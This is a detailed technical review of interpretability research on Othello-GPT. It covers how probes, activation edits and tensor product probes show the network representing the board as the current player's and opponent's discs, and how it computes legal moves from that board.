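The first term is the ownership direction, with its sign set by whose turn it is. A search through a black/white probe can therefore find the edit that Nanda and colleagues made, even if no one has thought to label pieces as mine and theirs. The second term shifts the network's representation of whose turn it is, which may be one reason the search is less clean. The success of the original edits was evidence that the network uses a board, but it gave little evidence about whether that board is black/white or mine/theirs.

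The vector addition is more informative because the same "mine" vector has to make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's. If later layers used absolute colours, a fixed vector would push the disc towards the same colour on every turn, and about half of the flips would fail. An average of 0.10 errors is hard to reconcile with that many failures, unless nearly all the test positions had the same player to move.

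Both studies compared their edits only with no edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for further tests, including comparisons with random edits and with edits towards the wrong target, and for edits to leave unrelated information unchanged. The error count partly tests this last requirement, since an edit that garbled other squares would usually put illegal moves in the network's list.

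Editing one square can also change another. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a new network of the same design on 5 million random games and edited it with linear probes. In one example, flipping the corner disc on a1 should not have changed the legal moves. But the probe's directions for a1 and its neighbour b2 overlap, so the edit flipped b2 as well, and the network gave a low probability to a legal move. Baldwin could not tell whether the network stores neighbouring squares in overlapping directions or the probe uses b2 as a clue to a1.

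Baldwin's most drastic edit replaced the whole residual stream vector at the latest move. He made the new 512-number vector by running the probe backwards from the board of a different game. The replacement removes anything in the original vector that the probe doesn't read. When he made this edit in the middle layers, the network still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though not perfectly. Over roughly 28,000 replacements, layers 4 and 5 gave the best results, while the probe was most accurate at layer 6.

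The relative board seems to supply most of the information that later layers use at that position, although they can also draw on earlier positions. The best layers differ, which again shows that a variable can be easy to read at one layer while changing it has the most effect at another.

### Removing the probe's directions

The edits do not rule out another copy of the board outside the probe's directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests for one by deleting those directions and training a new probe on what is left.

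A probe with three classes gives each square three scores, and only the differences between them affect its answer. Two directions therefore carry everything that the probe uses for a square. One might separate mine from theirs, for example, and the other theirs from empty. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same plane as these two directions, the deletion is

$$x' = x - (u_1 \cdot x)\,u_1 - (u_2 \cdot x)\,u_2.$$

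The deletion leaves the other 510 dimensions unchanged. The study applied it to the residual stream at the end of layer 5, after training the first probe on 50,000 games. That probe was 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. The new probe, trained on the same games after the deletion, was 33% accurate, which the study describes as no better than random.

This is a strong result for a single deletion. If the network had also encoded ownership along a third direction, the new probe would have found it. Iterative nullspace projection, a standard method for erasing a variable, repeats the deletion many times because one round often leaves some information about the variable.

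The 33% accuracy is odd, however, because a probe that always answers "empty" gets about 46%. The study doesn't explain the figure, but it may have averaged accuracy over the three classes, in which case a constant answer would score exactly one third. Either way, the drop is large enough to make the conclusion fairly safe.

The study retrained only a linear probe, so the model could still hold a second copy in nonlinear form. Both tests could miss a copy that represented ownership as a product of two other features, or one that stored several squares along the same directions at different magnitudes. The copy can't consist of one direction for colour and another for the turn, because a linear probe for black and white would have detected that.

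The study does not report two tests that would help settle this. The first is to train a nonlinear probe after the deletion. If the probe scored well above Garg's floor, some form of the board would have survived, though the probe might have computed part of it. The second is to run the remaining layers after the deletion and count how many of the predicted moves are legal. If the network still predicted legal moves, it would have to be using another copy of the board or rebuilding it from earlier positions.

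The edits give some reason to think the network may store board information redundantly. The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, or that the network repairs its own computation after an edit, as some language models do. The deletion test covered only one layer, so it did not check for copies in other layers.

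### Positions after a pass

Inside the network, "mine" could depend on which player is to move or on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. After one pass, and until the next, the two definitions give every disc opposite labels, so these positions could show which variable the network tracks.

This works only if the list of moves omits passes. Chawla and colleagues count a pass as a move, so every entry in the list changes the player and the two definitions always agree. Othello-GPT is a better subject because the games that Cao and colleagues use don't mark passes. When one player passes, the list just shows the other player moving twice in a row.

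Garg measured how often Othello-GPT's most probable move was legal. It was legal in 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of those after a pass. The error rate after a pass is more than 20 times the overall rate, but the network still handles passes well, even though its input does not mark them.

Othello-GPT couldn't reliably predict legal moves after a pass by counting moves alone. Counting would assign the turn to the player who just passed, who has no legal move. A network that predicted moves for that player would find a legal one only by luck, so Othello-GPT must somehow detect that the other player moves again.

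The network might handle a pass by relabeling the discs on its internal board, so that "mine" refers to the player who actually moves next. Or it might keep labels that follow the move count and swap the two players' roles in later layers. Both would produce legal moves, so the legal-move rate cannot distinguish between them.

A researcher could separate these possibilities quite easily by training a linear probe on positions before any pass, where the definitions agree, and running it on positions after one pass. Scored against labels based on the player to move, the probe should get nearly every disc right if the network tracks that player, and nearly every disc backwards if it tracks the count.

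No published study appears to report this test. Nanda and colleagues defined "mine" by odd and even timesteps, and so did Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). Cao and colleagues instead replayed each game to find out whose turn it was. Probes have exceeded 99% accuracy with both kinds of label, but these averages provide little evidence about passes. Garg found only 34 illegal predictions among 58,992, so at most about 2,600 of those positions, under 5%, can have come after a pass. Cao and colleagues excluded positions with a pass from their tests of the rules.

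Baldwin labelled each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player to move. He called this "more subtle than just switching every other state" because a player sometimes has to pass, so the colours don't always alternate. He also trained a linear probe to read which colour plays next, and it was more than 99% accurate. When he added the "black to play" direction after the first layer in a position with White to move, the model's predictions shifted to nearly the right moves for Black. The board that his other probes read in later layers also changed, but "mine" and "theirs" did not swap exactly.

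The turn therefore affects how Baldwin's network computes the board. But he gives no separate accuracy for positions after a pass, and if passes are rare, a variable that followed the move count could also score above 99%. Whether the variable follows the turn or the count may also differ between layers, because a move's place in the list is available from the start, while the network can detect an unmarked pass only after it has worked out much of the board.

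## How Othello-GPT computes the relative board

Othello-GPT has eight layers. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move per layer would take about 60 layers, so the model has to compute the boards for all positions in parallel. According to Nanda, it finishes the board in about five layers.

Researchers have worked out parts of this computation. Roughly, the network finds the empty squares first, then the owners of the discs and then the legal moves, although these stages overlap. (Most of the papers number layers from zero, so the layer they call 5 is the sixth layer here.)

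### Empty squares

The network can find the empty squares just from which tokens have appeared so far. The residual stream at each move starts with only that move's token, so attention heads have to bring in the earlier ones.

Nanda and colleagues found out what the heads bring by multiplying weight matrices, without running the network on any games. A head applies two matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, to whatever it reads. If it reads the starting vector for a move on square $s$, it passes on

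$$\text{PLAYED}_h(s) = \text{Emb}(s)\, V_h\, O_h.$$

The cosine similarity between this vector and the probe's "empty" direction for the same square averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space would usually have a similarity within 0.1 of zero, so these vectors are much closer to opposite than chance would explain. The first-layer heads mark a square as filled by pushing the residual stream away from the "empty" direction.

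This step does nearly all the work. A probe that only has to tell empty squares from filled ones was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's heads acted and 98.9% accurate just after, before that layer's neurons had done anything. (The first figure is fairly high because a move's place in the list indicates how full the board is.)

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a research note that follows the same computation through individual games, found a separate mechanism for the latest move. For each of the 60 squares, the first layer seems to have exactly one neuron that activates only when someone has just played there and writes "not empty". This looks unnecessary because the starting vector already identifies the latest move, and the note suggests that the network may have spare capacity.

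According to the note, one head carries the move made one turn before, and another carries the move made two turns before. Other heads seem to cover the rest of the game, but the note does not fully trace them.

### Heads that follow one player

The heads also sort the moves by player. Nanda and colleagues took 4,569 partial games that contained a particular move, replaced it with another, and measured how much each first-layer head changed the reading for "empty". Some heads reacted only if the current player had made the move, and others only if the opponent had.

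A head of this kind attends to every second move. Suppose that nobody has passed and White has just made move 20. Black is about to play, and moves 19, 17 and 15 were Black's. One move later, White is about to play, and moves 20, 18 and 16 were White's. In both cases, a head that looks one, three and five moves back collects discs placed by the player about to move. If the head writes the same vector for a square regardless of who played there, that vector means that the player about to move placed the disc. To turn this into a colour, a later part of the network would have to multiply it by whose turn it is, which is the product that the linear probes could not compute.

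This explains how the network computes ownership, but not why it uses ownership. A head could also attend to all the odd-numbered moves, which are Black's, to collect discs by colour. That might be easier, because the head would attend to the same moves whichever move it was attending from.

With relative labels, almost every disc changes its label on every turn. This would mean a lot of extra work for a program that stores a single board, but a transformer builds a separate board at each position in the move list, so it never has to relabel an old one.

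Hazineh and colleagues classified the attention heads in their own eight-layer network by what the heads attend to. Heads that follow one player made up about 62% of the first layer, 75% of the second, nearly all of the third and fourth, and 87% of the fifth and sixth. Their share fell to about a quarter in the last two layers. The early ones cover the whole game, while later ones attend mostly to recent moves. They concluded that the network has largely computed who owns each disc by about the fifth layer, which agrees with Nanda's estimate for Othello-GPT. Even a one-layer network had heads that follow one player.

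On their own, though, these heads identify only who placed each disc. Captures later change the owner of many discs, and Garg's comparison with a floor showed that Othello-GPT tracks most of these changes.

### Captured discs

Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to find the discs that the latest move had flipped. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged squares that held a flipped disc with the share of flipped discs that the probe found. Accuracy would be misleading because most moves flip only a few discs, so a probe that labeled every square "not flipped" would still score well. The F1 score rose from 75% at the first point they tested in the residual stream to 97% at the sixth.

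Earlier work had looked only for states of the board, but "flipped" describes a change from one board to the next. Nanda and colleagues call it an unexpected encoding. You can't determine it from a single board using either set of labels, so a researcher who probed only for the current position would have missed it.

The flipped variable also has an odd relationship with the relative board. Let $f = 1$ if the latest move flipped a disc and $f = 0$ if it did not. A flip reverses the disc's colour $c$, and the turn $t$ reverses after every move. Ownership is $m = c \times t$, so

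$$m_{\text{after}} = (2f - 1)\, m_{\text{before}}.$$

A move changes the relative label of every disc except the ones it flips. This is why the disc on d4 in the sample game stayed "theirs" through two flips. Nanda and colleagues' description of "flipped" as the difference between the previous board and the current one is right for colours but not for relative labels. A disc is now "theirs" if the player who has just moved already owned it or has just captured it.

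To test whether later layers use the variable, researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for the square of a disc that had just flipped. If the edit works, the network should predict the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

That is a 71% drop, compared with 96% when they flipped a disc through the ownership directions. The direction clearly affects the output, but the interpretation is less certain than for the board edits because every flipped disc is also "theirs". The two directions may therefore overlap, and some of the effect may come from changing the ownership reading directly.

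### Rough rules and later corrections

A player works out which discs a move captures by looking at the board before the move, but Othello-GPT mostly can't do this. A head in the third layer can only read what earlier positions in the move sequence contained when they entered that layer. If boards are finished after the fifth layer, the earlier boards are still incomplete at that point. They become available in finished form only when the current board is finished too, so the early layers have to use partial information.

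*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one way Othello-GPT computes the relative board. It starts with the sixth move of a game, played on e1 at the top edge of the board. (The note letters the rows and numbers the columns, as Nanda does, so e1 is A4 in its notation.) After the first layer, the probe gave "mine" and "theirs" about equal probability for the disc on e3, two squares below. After the second layer, it correctly classified the disc as "theirs".

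Much of the change came from a few neurons in the second layer. One of them, neuron 421, activates when someone has just played e1 and pushes e2, e3 and e4 towards "theirs". The signal for that move comes from the starting vector and the first-layer neuron for e1. By the note's estimate, this route accounts for 20 to 25% of the change on e3.

This rule holds only approximately in Othello, because a move on e1 can capture discs along the top row or a diagonal without capturing any in the e column. In 13 of the 50 games checked for the note, e2 or e3 was not "theirs" after the move on e1.

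- In six of these games, at least one of the two squares was empty. The neuron stayed inactive in all six.
- In the other seven, at least one of the squares held a disc of the player about to move. The neuron activated anyway and pushed the board in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the error, in every case by the fifth layer.

The neuron thus follows a rule like "if e1 was just played and e2 and e3 are filled, move e2, e3 and e4 towards theirs". The note also found how the network checks e2. Another neuron in the first layer suppresses neuron 421 unless e2 appeared earlier in the list, and three attention heads carry that information from the position where e2 was played. (It did not trace the check on e3.)

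Cao and colleagues describe a neuron in this layer as activating after a move that outflanks discs and flipping those discs on the internal board. This slightly overstates what neuron 421 detects. It responds to whether the squares are filled, but not to who owns the discs or whether the line has the right disc at its far end. We should expect something like this in an early layer, because the first layer has already computed almost exactly which squares are filled, while ownership is still uncertain.

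The note conjectures that Othello-GPT computes its board from very many rules of this kind, each tied to particular squares and each wrong some of the time. The network would add up the results of these rules to get a board that is nearly always right, rather than use a general procedure for captures. That would fit the gradual rise in probe accuracy from layer to layer, but a single worked example can't establish how much of the board comes from such rules.

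Other mechanisms also contribute. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites 2025 work by Jim Maar, who described "flip" circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow local rules. The two accounts are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each mechanism contributes.

### From the board to legal moves

The last step is easier to follow, because each neuron can read the relative board at its own position. For example, Nanda's neuron 1393 in the sixth layer raises the score of a3 when b4 is "theirs" and c5 is "mine". He found that its input weights also match the probe's direction for "empty" on a3, the remaining condition for a legal move there.

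A neuron can test for all three with one weighted sum. Let $E$ be 1 if a3 is empty, $T$ be 1 if b4 is "theirs" and $M$ be 1 if c5 is "mine", and let each be 0 otherwise. An idealised version of the neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}(E + T + M - 2).$$

The result is 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. With a3 empty, some of the cases are:

| Disc on b4 | Disc on c5 | Player to move | $T$ | $M$ | Output |
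|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| black | white | White | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| white | black | White | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| white | white | Black | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The colours are reversed between the first two rows, and the same neuron gives the right answer for both players without needing information about whose turn it is. The real neuron uses a smoother function than ReLU and has less tidy weights, but works on the same principle.

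A move to a square can be legal through many lines, since the run of opposing discs can go in several directions and vary in length. There are 16 possible lines for a3 and 960 for all 60 playable squares. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, enough for a separate detector for every line. Each line combines squares and owners, which *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* points out are distinct concepts.

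*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for such detectors without inspecting neurons one at a time. It trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict the neuron's activation from the true board. The tree could split on whether a square was mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the latest move, and whether its disc had just flipped. Each path through the tree to a high activation is a list of conditions, and the neuron activates when every condition on at least one path holds.

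Although the trees made at most four splits on each path, they explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) in the sixth layer. Neurons that the trees explained this well were most common in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees predicted activations better than a linear model did, as one would expect if neurons respond to combinations of squares.

A tree needs only four questions to check an empty square, two opposing discs and one of the player's own. By simple counting, 532 of the 960 lines are that short. According to the study, shallow trees may miss neurons that respond to longer lines, so the number of rule-following neurons could be higher. The trees also received only relative labels, so their success shows that these labels describe the neurons well, but not whether they do so better than black and white labels.

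The study then tested whether the neurons affect the model's move probabilities. For each playable square, it chose two lines of three squares, either of which would make a move there legal. It set the neurons that matched the first line to zero and compared the effect in positions where only the first line was present with the effect in positions where only the second was. If the neurons do what their trees describe, the move's probability should fall much more in the first group.

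It did, though the size of the difference depends on the measure. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle four-by-four block, where the effect was clearest:

| Effect on the move | First line present | Second line present |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 7.7% | 0.8% |

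The tenfold difference in the last row applies to only a small share of the positions. In about two thirds of the positions where the first line was present, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even without the neurons that were supposed to detect that line. The study concludes that it has not found all the mechanisms involved.

A few explanations are plausible. A third line may have made the same move legal, since the comparison only excluded a second. The trees may also have missed some of the relevant neurons. The network was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step, so it may have learned backups. Nanda saw a hint of this when he changed some activations and the last layer's neurons partly compensated.

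### Moves that appear before the board

If the network always computed the board and then read the legal moves from it, the board would be complete no later than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues used the probes to find the first layer at which all 64 squares were right. They also applied the network's final matrix to the stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers, to find the first layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

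In the first half of the game, the results mostly fit the expected order. From about move 30, the moves often came first, and this became more common as the game went on.

One possible reason is that requiring all 64 squares to be right is too strict a test, since a single wrong disc in a far corner may not affect which moves are legal. Two further comparisons loosened this requirement. The first required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the second required only the squares needed to justify each legal move. Moves still came before the board in late positions.

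As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move. When every empty square is legal, a network can use a simpler shortcut and get all the legal moves right by ranking empty squares above filled ones, without computing which player owns each disc. Othello-GPT has computed which squares are empty by the end of the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may combine "empty" with other simple features, such as whether a square lies on the border.

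The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not determine whether the network does less to compute the board because it has shortcuts, or learned shortcuts because the board is hard for it to compute.

Hazineh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own network. Their single-layer edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and they proposed that predictions late in the game might rely only on surface statistics of the moves. In Othello-GPT, editing the board still changed late-game predictions in the way Nanda and colleagues expected, so those predictions depend on the board too. The model probably gets a quick first answer from the shortcuts and refines it using the board in later layers.

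The board representation is also less accurate for squares that do not affect the next legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* trained a new network on random games, and linear probes read these squares less accurately than the others at every layer. The gap grew with depth, but the probes still read these squares better than chance.

Othello-GPT is trained to predict the next move, yet it also records squares that don't affect that move. The study separated the training signal into three parts: one from predicting the next move, one from later predictions that draw on the current position, and one from the network's use of the same weights at every position. For squares that don't affect the next move, the first part was indistinguishable from zero and the other two were positive. The second can be positive because a disc that doesn't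 matter now may matter ten moves later, and the third because a circuit that tracks e2 in one position will also track it in others.

This also helps to explain why Vafa and colleagues found the internal board to be fragile, particularly when different boards allow the same next moves. Distinguishing such boards does less to reduce the network's training loss.

The relative board explains much of Othello-GPT's output, but not all of it. It works best for the opening and middle of the game and for squares that affect the next move. Near the end of the game, a full explanation would also have to include the shortcuts.

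### Why ownership suits the game

We can now make the usual explanation for the relative board, that Othello's rules are the same for both players, more precise. Write a board $B$ as a list of 64 numbers, $+1$ for black, $-1$ for white and $0$ for empty, and let $t$ be $+1$ if Black is to move and $-1$ if White is. Let $L(B, t)$ be the set of legal moves. If we reverse every disc and also change whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same:

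$$L(-B, -t) = L(B, t).$$

The relative board is $tB$, which reverses the signs when White is to move. It follows that

$$L(B, t) = L(tB, +1).$$

This is trivial when Black is to move, and follows from the symmetry above when White is to move. The right-hand side contains only the relative board, so the relative board is enough to work out every legal move without knowing the colours or the turn. Working out the legal moves from the absolute board also requires knowing whose turn it is, because the same discs usually allow Black and White different moves.

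Captures have the same symmetry, and every game starts from the same relative board. In principle, a network could therefore follow an entire game without representing black or white. Passes are not marked in the move sequence, but the network could handle them by reversing the signs whenever the expected player has no legal move.

The saving comes to 960 line detectors, since a network that used colours would need a separate set for each player.

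The symmetry is a fact about Othello and needs no experiment. Probes and edits support the claim that the network holds and uses the relative board, but they don't test whether the symmetry is why training produced it. The paper by Nanda and colleagues and Nanda's own post both introduce the symmetry explanation with "in hindsight". It fits the result well, but it was proposed after the result was known.

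A better test would break the symmetry between the players. Chawla and colleagues define a family of Othello-like games by their starting board, their rule for legal moves and their rule for updating the board. This framework could be adapted so that Black captures only along rows and columns and White only along diagonals. Only one player could then capture along each line, so relative labels would no longer reduce the number of detectors needed. If symmetry is the reason for the relative board, networks trained on this game should rely on it less, or differ between training runs in whether they use it. If they still always learned "mine" and "theirs", the cause would more likely be something else, perhaps how attention heads learn to alternate between moves.

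## Whether squares and owners are separate parts of the code

A linear probe for the relative board has three rows of weights for each of the 64 squares, or 192 directions in all. Researchers train the rows for each square separately, so nothing in the method relates "mine on c3" to "mine on c4", which has the same owner, or to "theirs on c3", which has the same square. The network might build its directions from shared parts for owners and squares, or it might have learned each direction on its own. An ordinary probe gives 192 separate directions in either case, so this set of directions could be another description that comes from the researchers rather than the network.

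### Multiplying squares by owners

Suppose a network had one vector for each square and one for each label, and added up the vectors that apply. If a1 is mine and b1 is theirs, the total is the sum of the vectors for a1, b1, "mine" and "theirs". If the two discs swap owners, the total is the same, so no later layer could distinguish the two boards. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the sentences "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", which contain the same words.

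One solution is the tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It multiplies where the failed scheme adds. Every number in a square's vector $r_s$ multiplies every number in the vector $f$ of the label on that square, which gives a small table of numbers. The tables for all squares then add up to one table for the board, the binding matrix:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}.$$

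Here $y(s)$ is the label on square $s$. To check whether square $s$ has label $c$, one multiplies the table by both vectors again, which gives the score $r_s^{\top} B f_c$.

Take two squares with vectors $r_{a1} = (1, 0)$ and $r_{b1} = (0, 1)$, and two labels with vectors $f_{\text{mine}} = (1, 0)$ and $f_{\text{theirs}} = (0, 1)$. If a1 is mine and b1 is theirs, the binding matrix is the first one below. If the owners swap, it is the second:

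$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "a1 is mine" is the top left entry, which is 1 for the first board and 0 for the second.

The square vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If $r_{b1}$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the scores for the first board become:

| Square | Mine | Theirs |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| b1 | 0.6 | 1 |

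The correct label still scores highest on both squares, but by a smaller margin. Such a code can therefore represent 64 squares in fewer than 64 dimensions if some interference between the squares is acceptable.

### The tensor product probe

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg turned this scheme into a probe for Othello-GPT. The residual stream is a list of 512 numbers and not a table, so the probe first applies a learned linear map $M$ that turns the stream $x$ into a binding matrix. It then scores each square and label:

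$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} M(x) f_c.$$

Training adjusts the map, the 64 square vectors and the three label vectors together. The labels are still mine, theirs and empty, but all 64 squares now share the same three label vectors.

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for labels, the probe was about 99% accurate in a late layer, roughly as good as ordinary linear probes. It also has fewer weights:

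$$\text{ordinary: } 192 \times 512 = 98{,}304$$

$$\text{tensor product: } 64 \times 52 + 3 \times 2 + 52 \times 2 \times 512 = 56{,}582$$

Cao and colleagues later trained both kinds of probe on the same 20,000 games, using the sixth layer. The compact tensor product probe was 99.20% accurate and the ordinary probe 99.37%, so the compact one made about a quarter more mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also edited the board through the new probe. To change a disc on square $s$, they computed the change in the binding matrix, $r_s (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^{\top}$, converted it into a change in the residual stream and added that at every layer. On 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrong moves fell almost to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. They tried many edit strengths for each position, so these figures are close to a best case. Edits with ordinary linear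 probes, tested the same way, also reduced the average to near zero.

### Does a compact probe reveal the network's own parts?

For any one square and label, the new probe's score is still a weighted sum of the 512 activations. Each pair therefore has an effective direction,

$$\tilde{w}_{s,c} = M^{\top}\,\text{vec}(r_s f_c^{\top}),$$

where vec writes the table out as a list and $M$ stands for the map written as a matrix. The tensor product probe is thus a linear probe with a constraint on its 192 directions. It can't read anything that an ordinary linear probe couldn't, but it might show that the directions fit together.

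Lee and colleagues compared the effective directions with those of separately trained linear probes. With 64 dimensions for squares, the two sets matched almost perfectly. They explain that this had to happen because each square can then have its own row of the table, so the map can store the linear probe. With 56 dimensions, the match was looser but still close.

Two other findings are also less informative about the network than they look. The probe needs at least two label dimensions, but so would any probe of this form with three labels. If the labels were three points on a line, the score would rise steadily towards one end, and the middle label could never score highest. The number of weights falls partly because two directions per square are enough to choose among three labels, so an ordinary probe without redundant weights would need only $128 \times 512 = 65{,}536$. Removing the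 redundant weights accounts for nearly four fifths of the saving, and the rest comes from representing 64 squares in 52 dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary probe's weights were merely easy to compress. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the closest approximation to a matrix with a given number of independent directions. With about as many weights as the tensor product probe, the approximation was 85% accurate, and it needed 50% more weights to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because it was trained for accuracy, while the approximation was chosen only to be close to the original weights.

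In one of their control experiments, they gave each of the 192 pairs of square and label its own random vector, represented each board as the sum of its 64 vectors, and trained a tensor product probe on these sums. The probe reached 99% accuracy even though the vectors for "mine on c3" and "mine on c4", for example, were unrelated.

The map $M$ can build separate square and label factors even if the code contains none. In a space of 512 dimensions, 192 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can then send each one to any chosen vector, including the product of a square vector and a label vector. High accuracy and a small number of weights are therefore not evidence that Othello-GPT stores squares and owners separately.

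Lee and colleagues claim only that the model's linear directions can be factored into squares and colours. They say they are not claiming that the model performs tensor products or has separate parts for squares and colours.

The factors aren't unique, because stretching or rotating the label vectors and undoing the change in $M$ leaves every score the same. When Cao and colleagues retrained the probe with different random seeds, the angle between label vectors moved from 131° to 105° while accuracy stayed the same. This is a reason not to read much into the original study's plot of the label vectors, where one axis separates empty from filled and the other separates mine from theirs.

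### Neighbouring squares

In the 52-dimensional probe, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the square vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Lee and colleagues then used the number of rows and columns between two squares to predict how similar their vectors would be. This explained 54% of the variation in similarity for Othello-GPT, 24% for the random code, and 3% for a second control in which every square's label was independent of the others.

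The 24% shows that ordinary boards produce some of this geometry by themselves, probably because nearby discs often have the same owner. The rest seems to come from Othello-GPT's activations, although not necessarily from what it learned. Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the board's grid in the weights of linear probes even when the network being probed had random weights. A tensor product probe on an untrained network would be a useful third control.

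The geometry also appears without the factored probe. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) projected the directions of the linear probes trained by Nanda and colleagues onto two dimensions and found that rows and columns formed rough lines, as on a real board. Directions for nearby squares are therefore related, so "192 unrelated directions" probably misdescribes Othello-GPT. This fits Baldwin's experiment, in which an edit to a1 also flipped its neighbour b2. However, the network could relate squares to each other without having a separate part for ownership.

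### A better test

McCoy and colleagues use a test that could be more conclusive. They fit a tensor product model to predict a network's activations from the symbols in its input, but leave out certain letter-position pairs, for example by excluding every list with C in third place. They then test the model on lists that contain those pairs. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the model can infer the missing pair from C in other places and other letters in third place. It can't do this if the network uses an unrelated vector for every pair.

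They compare the results with a strict baseline. When a list contains $n$ missing pairs, a model could place all the familiar letters and guess where the other $n$ letters go among the $n$ open positions, which succeeds with probability $1/n!$. For most of the networks they studied, including several large language models, the fitted model did much better than this baseline. The exceptions were a transformer trained to interleave letters and the language model GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The test also separated systematic codes from others in networks whose codes they had built themselves.

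For Othello, a researcher could leave out every position where c3 is "theirs" and then test whether the model predicts the activations for those positions. Lee and colleagues do not report such a test.

Evidence from other networks makes a factored code plausible. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) found that tensor products fit the states of recurrent networks well. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted a single tensor product model to networks that copy or reverse lists of numbers, then used it to derive a separate linear probe for each position. These probes did about as well as ones trained in the usual way, which Zhang and McCoy take to suggest that probes for different positions draw on a shared representation of the numbers.

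The lists in that study had six positions and 20 possible numbers, so 26 vectors could replace 120. Othello has only three labels, so a network would gain much less by sharing them across squares.

It is also unclear what in Othello-GPT would use separate square and owner parts. The neurons that detect legal moves respond to particular combinations of squares and owners, so they can read the 192 directions without splitting them into parts. A component that works on only one part would be better evidence that the two are separate. For instance, it might exchange "mine" and "theirs" on every square at once after a pass.

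### One board code for several games

Chawla and colleagues approached the question of shared structure differently, by changing the game. They trained eight-layer transformers on one or two of these variants, with 20 million games of each:

- Classic is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip has the same rule for legal moves, but a capture flips only the two outermost discs of the captured line.
- DelFlank starts from a more spread-out board. Players may move next to any of their own discs, and captured discs disappear instead of flipping.
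- Iago has the rules of Classic but reshuffles the tokens, so that the token for one square in Classic usually stands for a different square in Iago.

Linear probes could read the board in every variant. The labels were always "mine", "yours" and "empty", so the study does not compare relative labels with "black" and "white". Both players also follow the same rules in all four games, so the study does not test whether that symmetry is why the models represent the board in relative terms.

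In a network trained on both Classic and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for the two games were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. Editing the board in one game with the other game's directions changed the predicted moves almost as well as using the game's own directions, even for DelFlank.

The two games therefore share enough of a code that vectors from one can steer the other. The overlap could still be partial. The researchers added their vectors at all eight layers, which they note may be stronger than necessary, so a vector that points only partly in the right direction could be enough.

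By contrast, matching directions for Classic and Iago had a similarity of about 0.03, no higher than chance. But a single rotation of the whole activation space aligned the two sets to a similarity of 0.98. Rotations in 512 dimensions can align even random sets to 0.68, but that is far below 0.98.

To test how the rotation affects the network's behaviour, Chawla and colleagues fed in the moves of a Classic game, rotated the residual stream at one layer, and compared the output with the legal moves for Iago. A score of 1 means that the predicted probabilities are exactly right, and 0 means that they are no better than uniform guessing. The rotation raised the score from −2.9 to close to 1 at every layer except the last, where the network has no layers left to process the rotated board.

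The network arranges the squares in the same way for both games, although the tokens differ. This suggests that the arrangement reflects the board and the rules rather than how the network encodes particular tokens. It doesn't mean that the network uses the same direction for a given square in both games. The network may represent the Iago board in separate directions, or it may use the Classic directions for different squares. Comparing each Iago direction with all the Classic ones would distinguish these possibilities.

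### Where the games come apart

The same list of moves is often legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produces different boards. Squares where the two boards are more likely to disagree have less similar probe directions across the two games. By the eighth layer, the chance of disagreement explained 95% of the variation in this similarity from square to square. The directions for "empty" stayed almost identical, because a move fills its square permanently in both games.

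This fits poorly with a strict separation of squares and owners. If only a square's vector changed between games, its "empty" direction should change too. If only the vector for "mine" changed, the change should affect every square. The network seems to adjust particular combinations of square and owner. However, it may keep one common board and add a correction, which the probes for each game then pick up.

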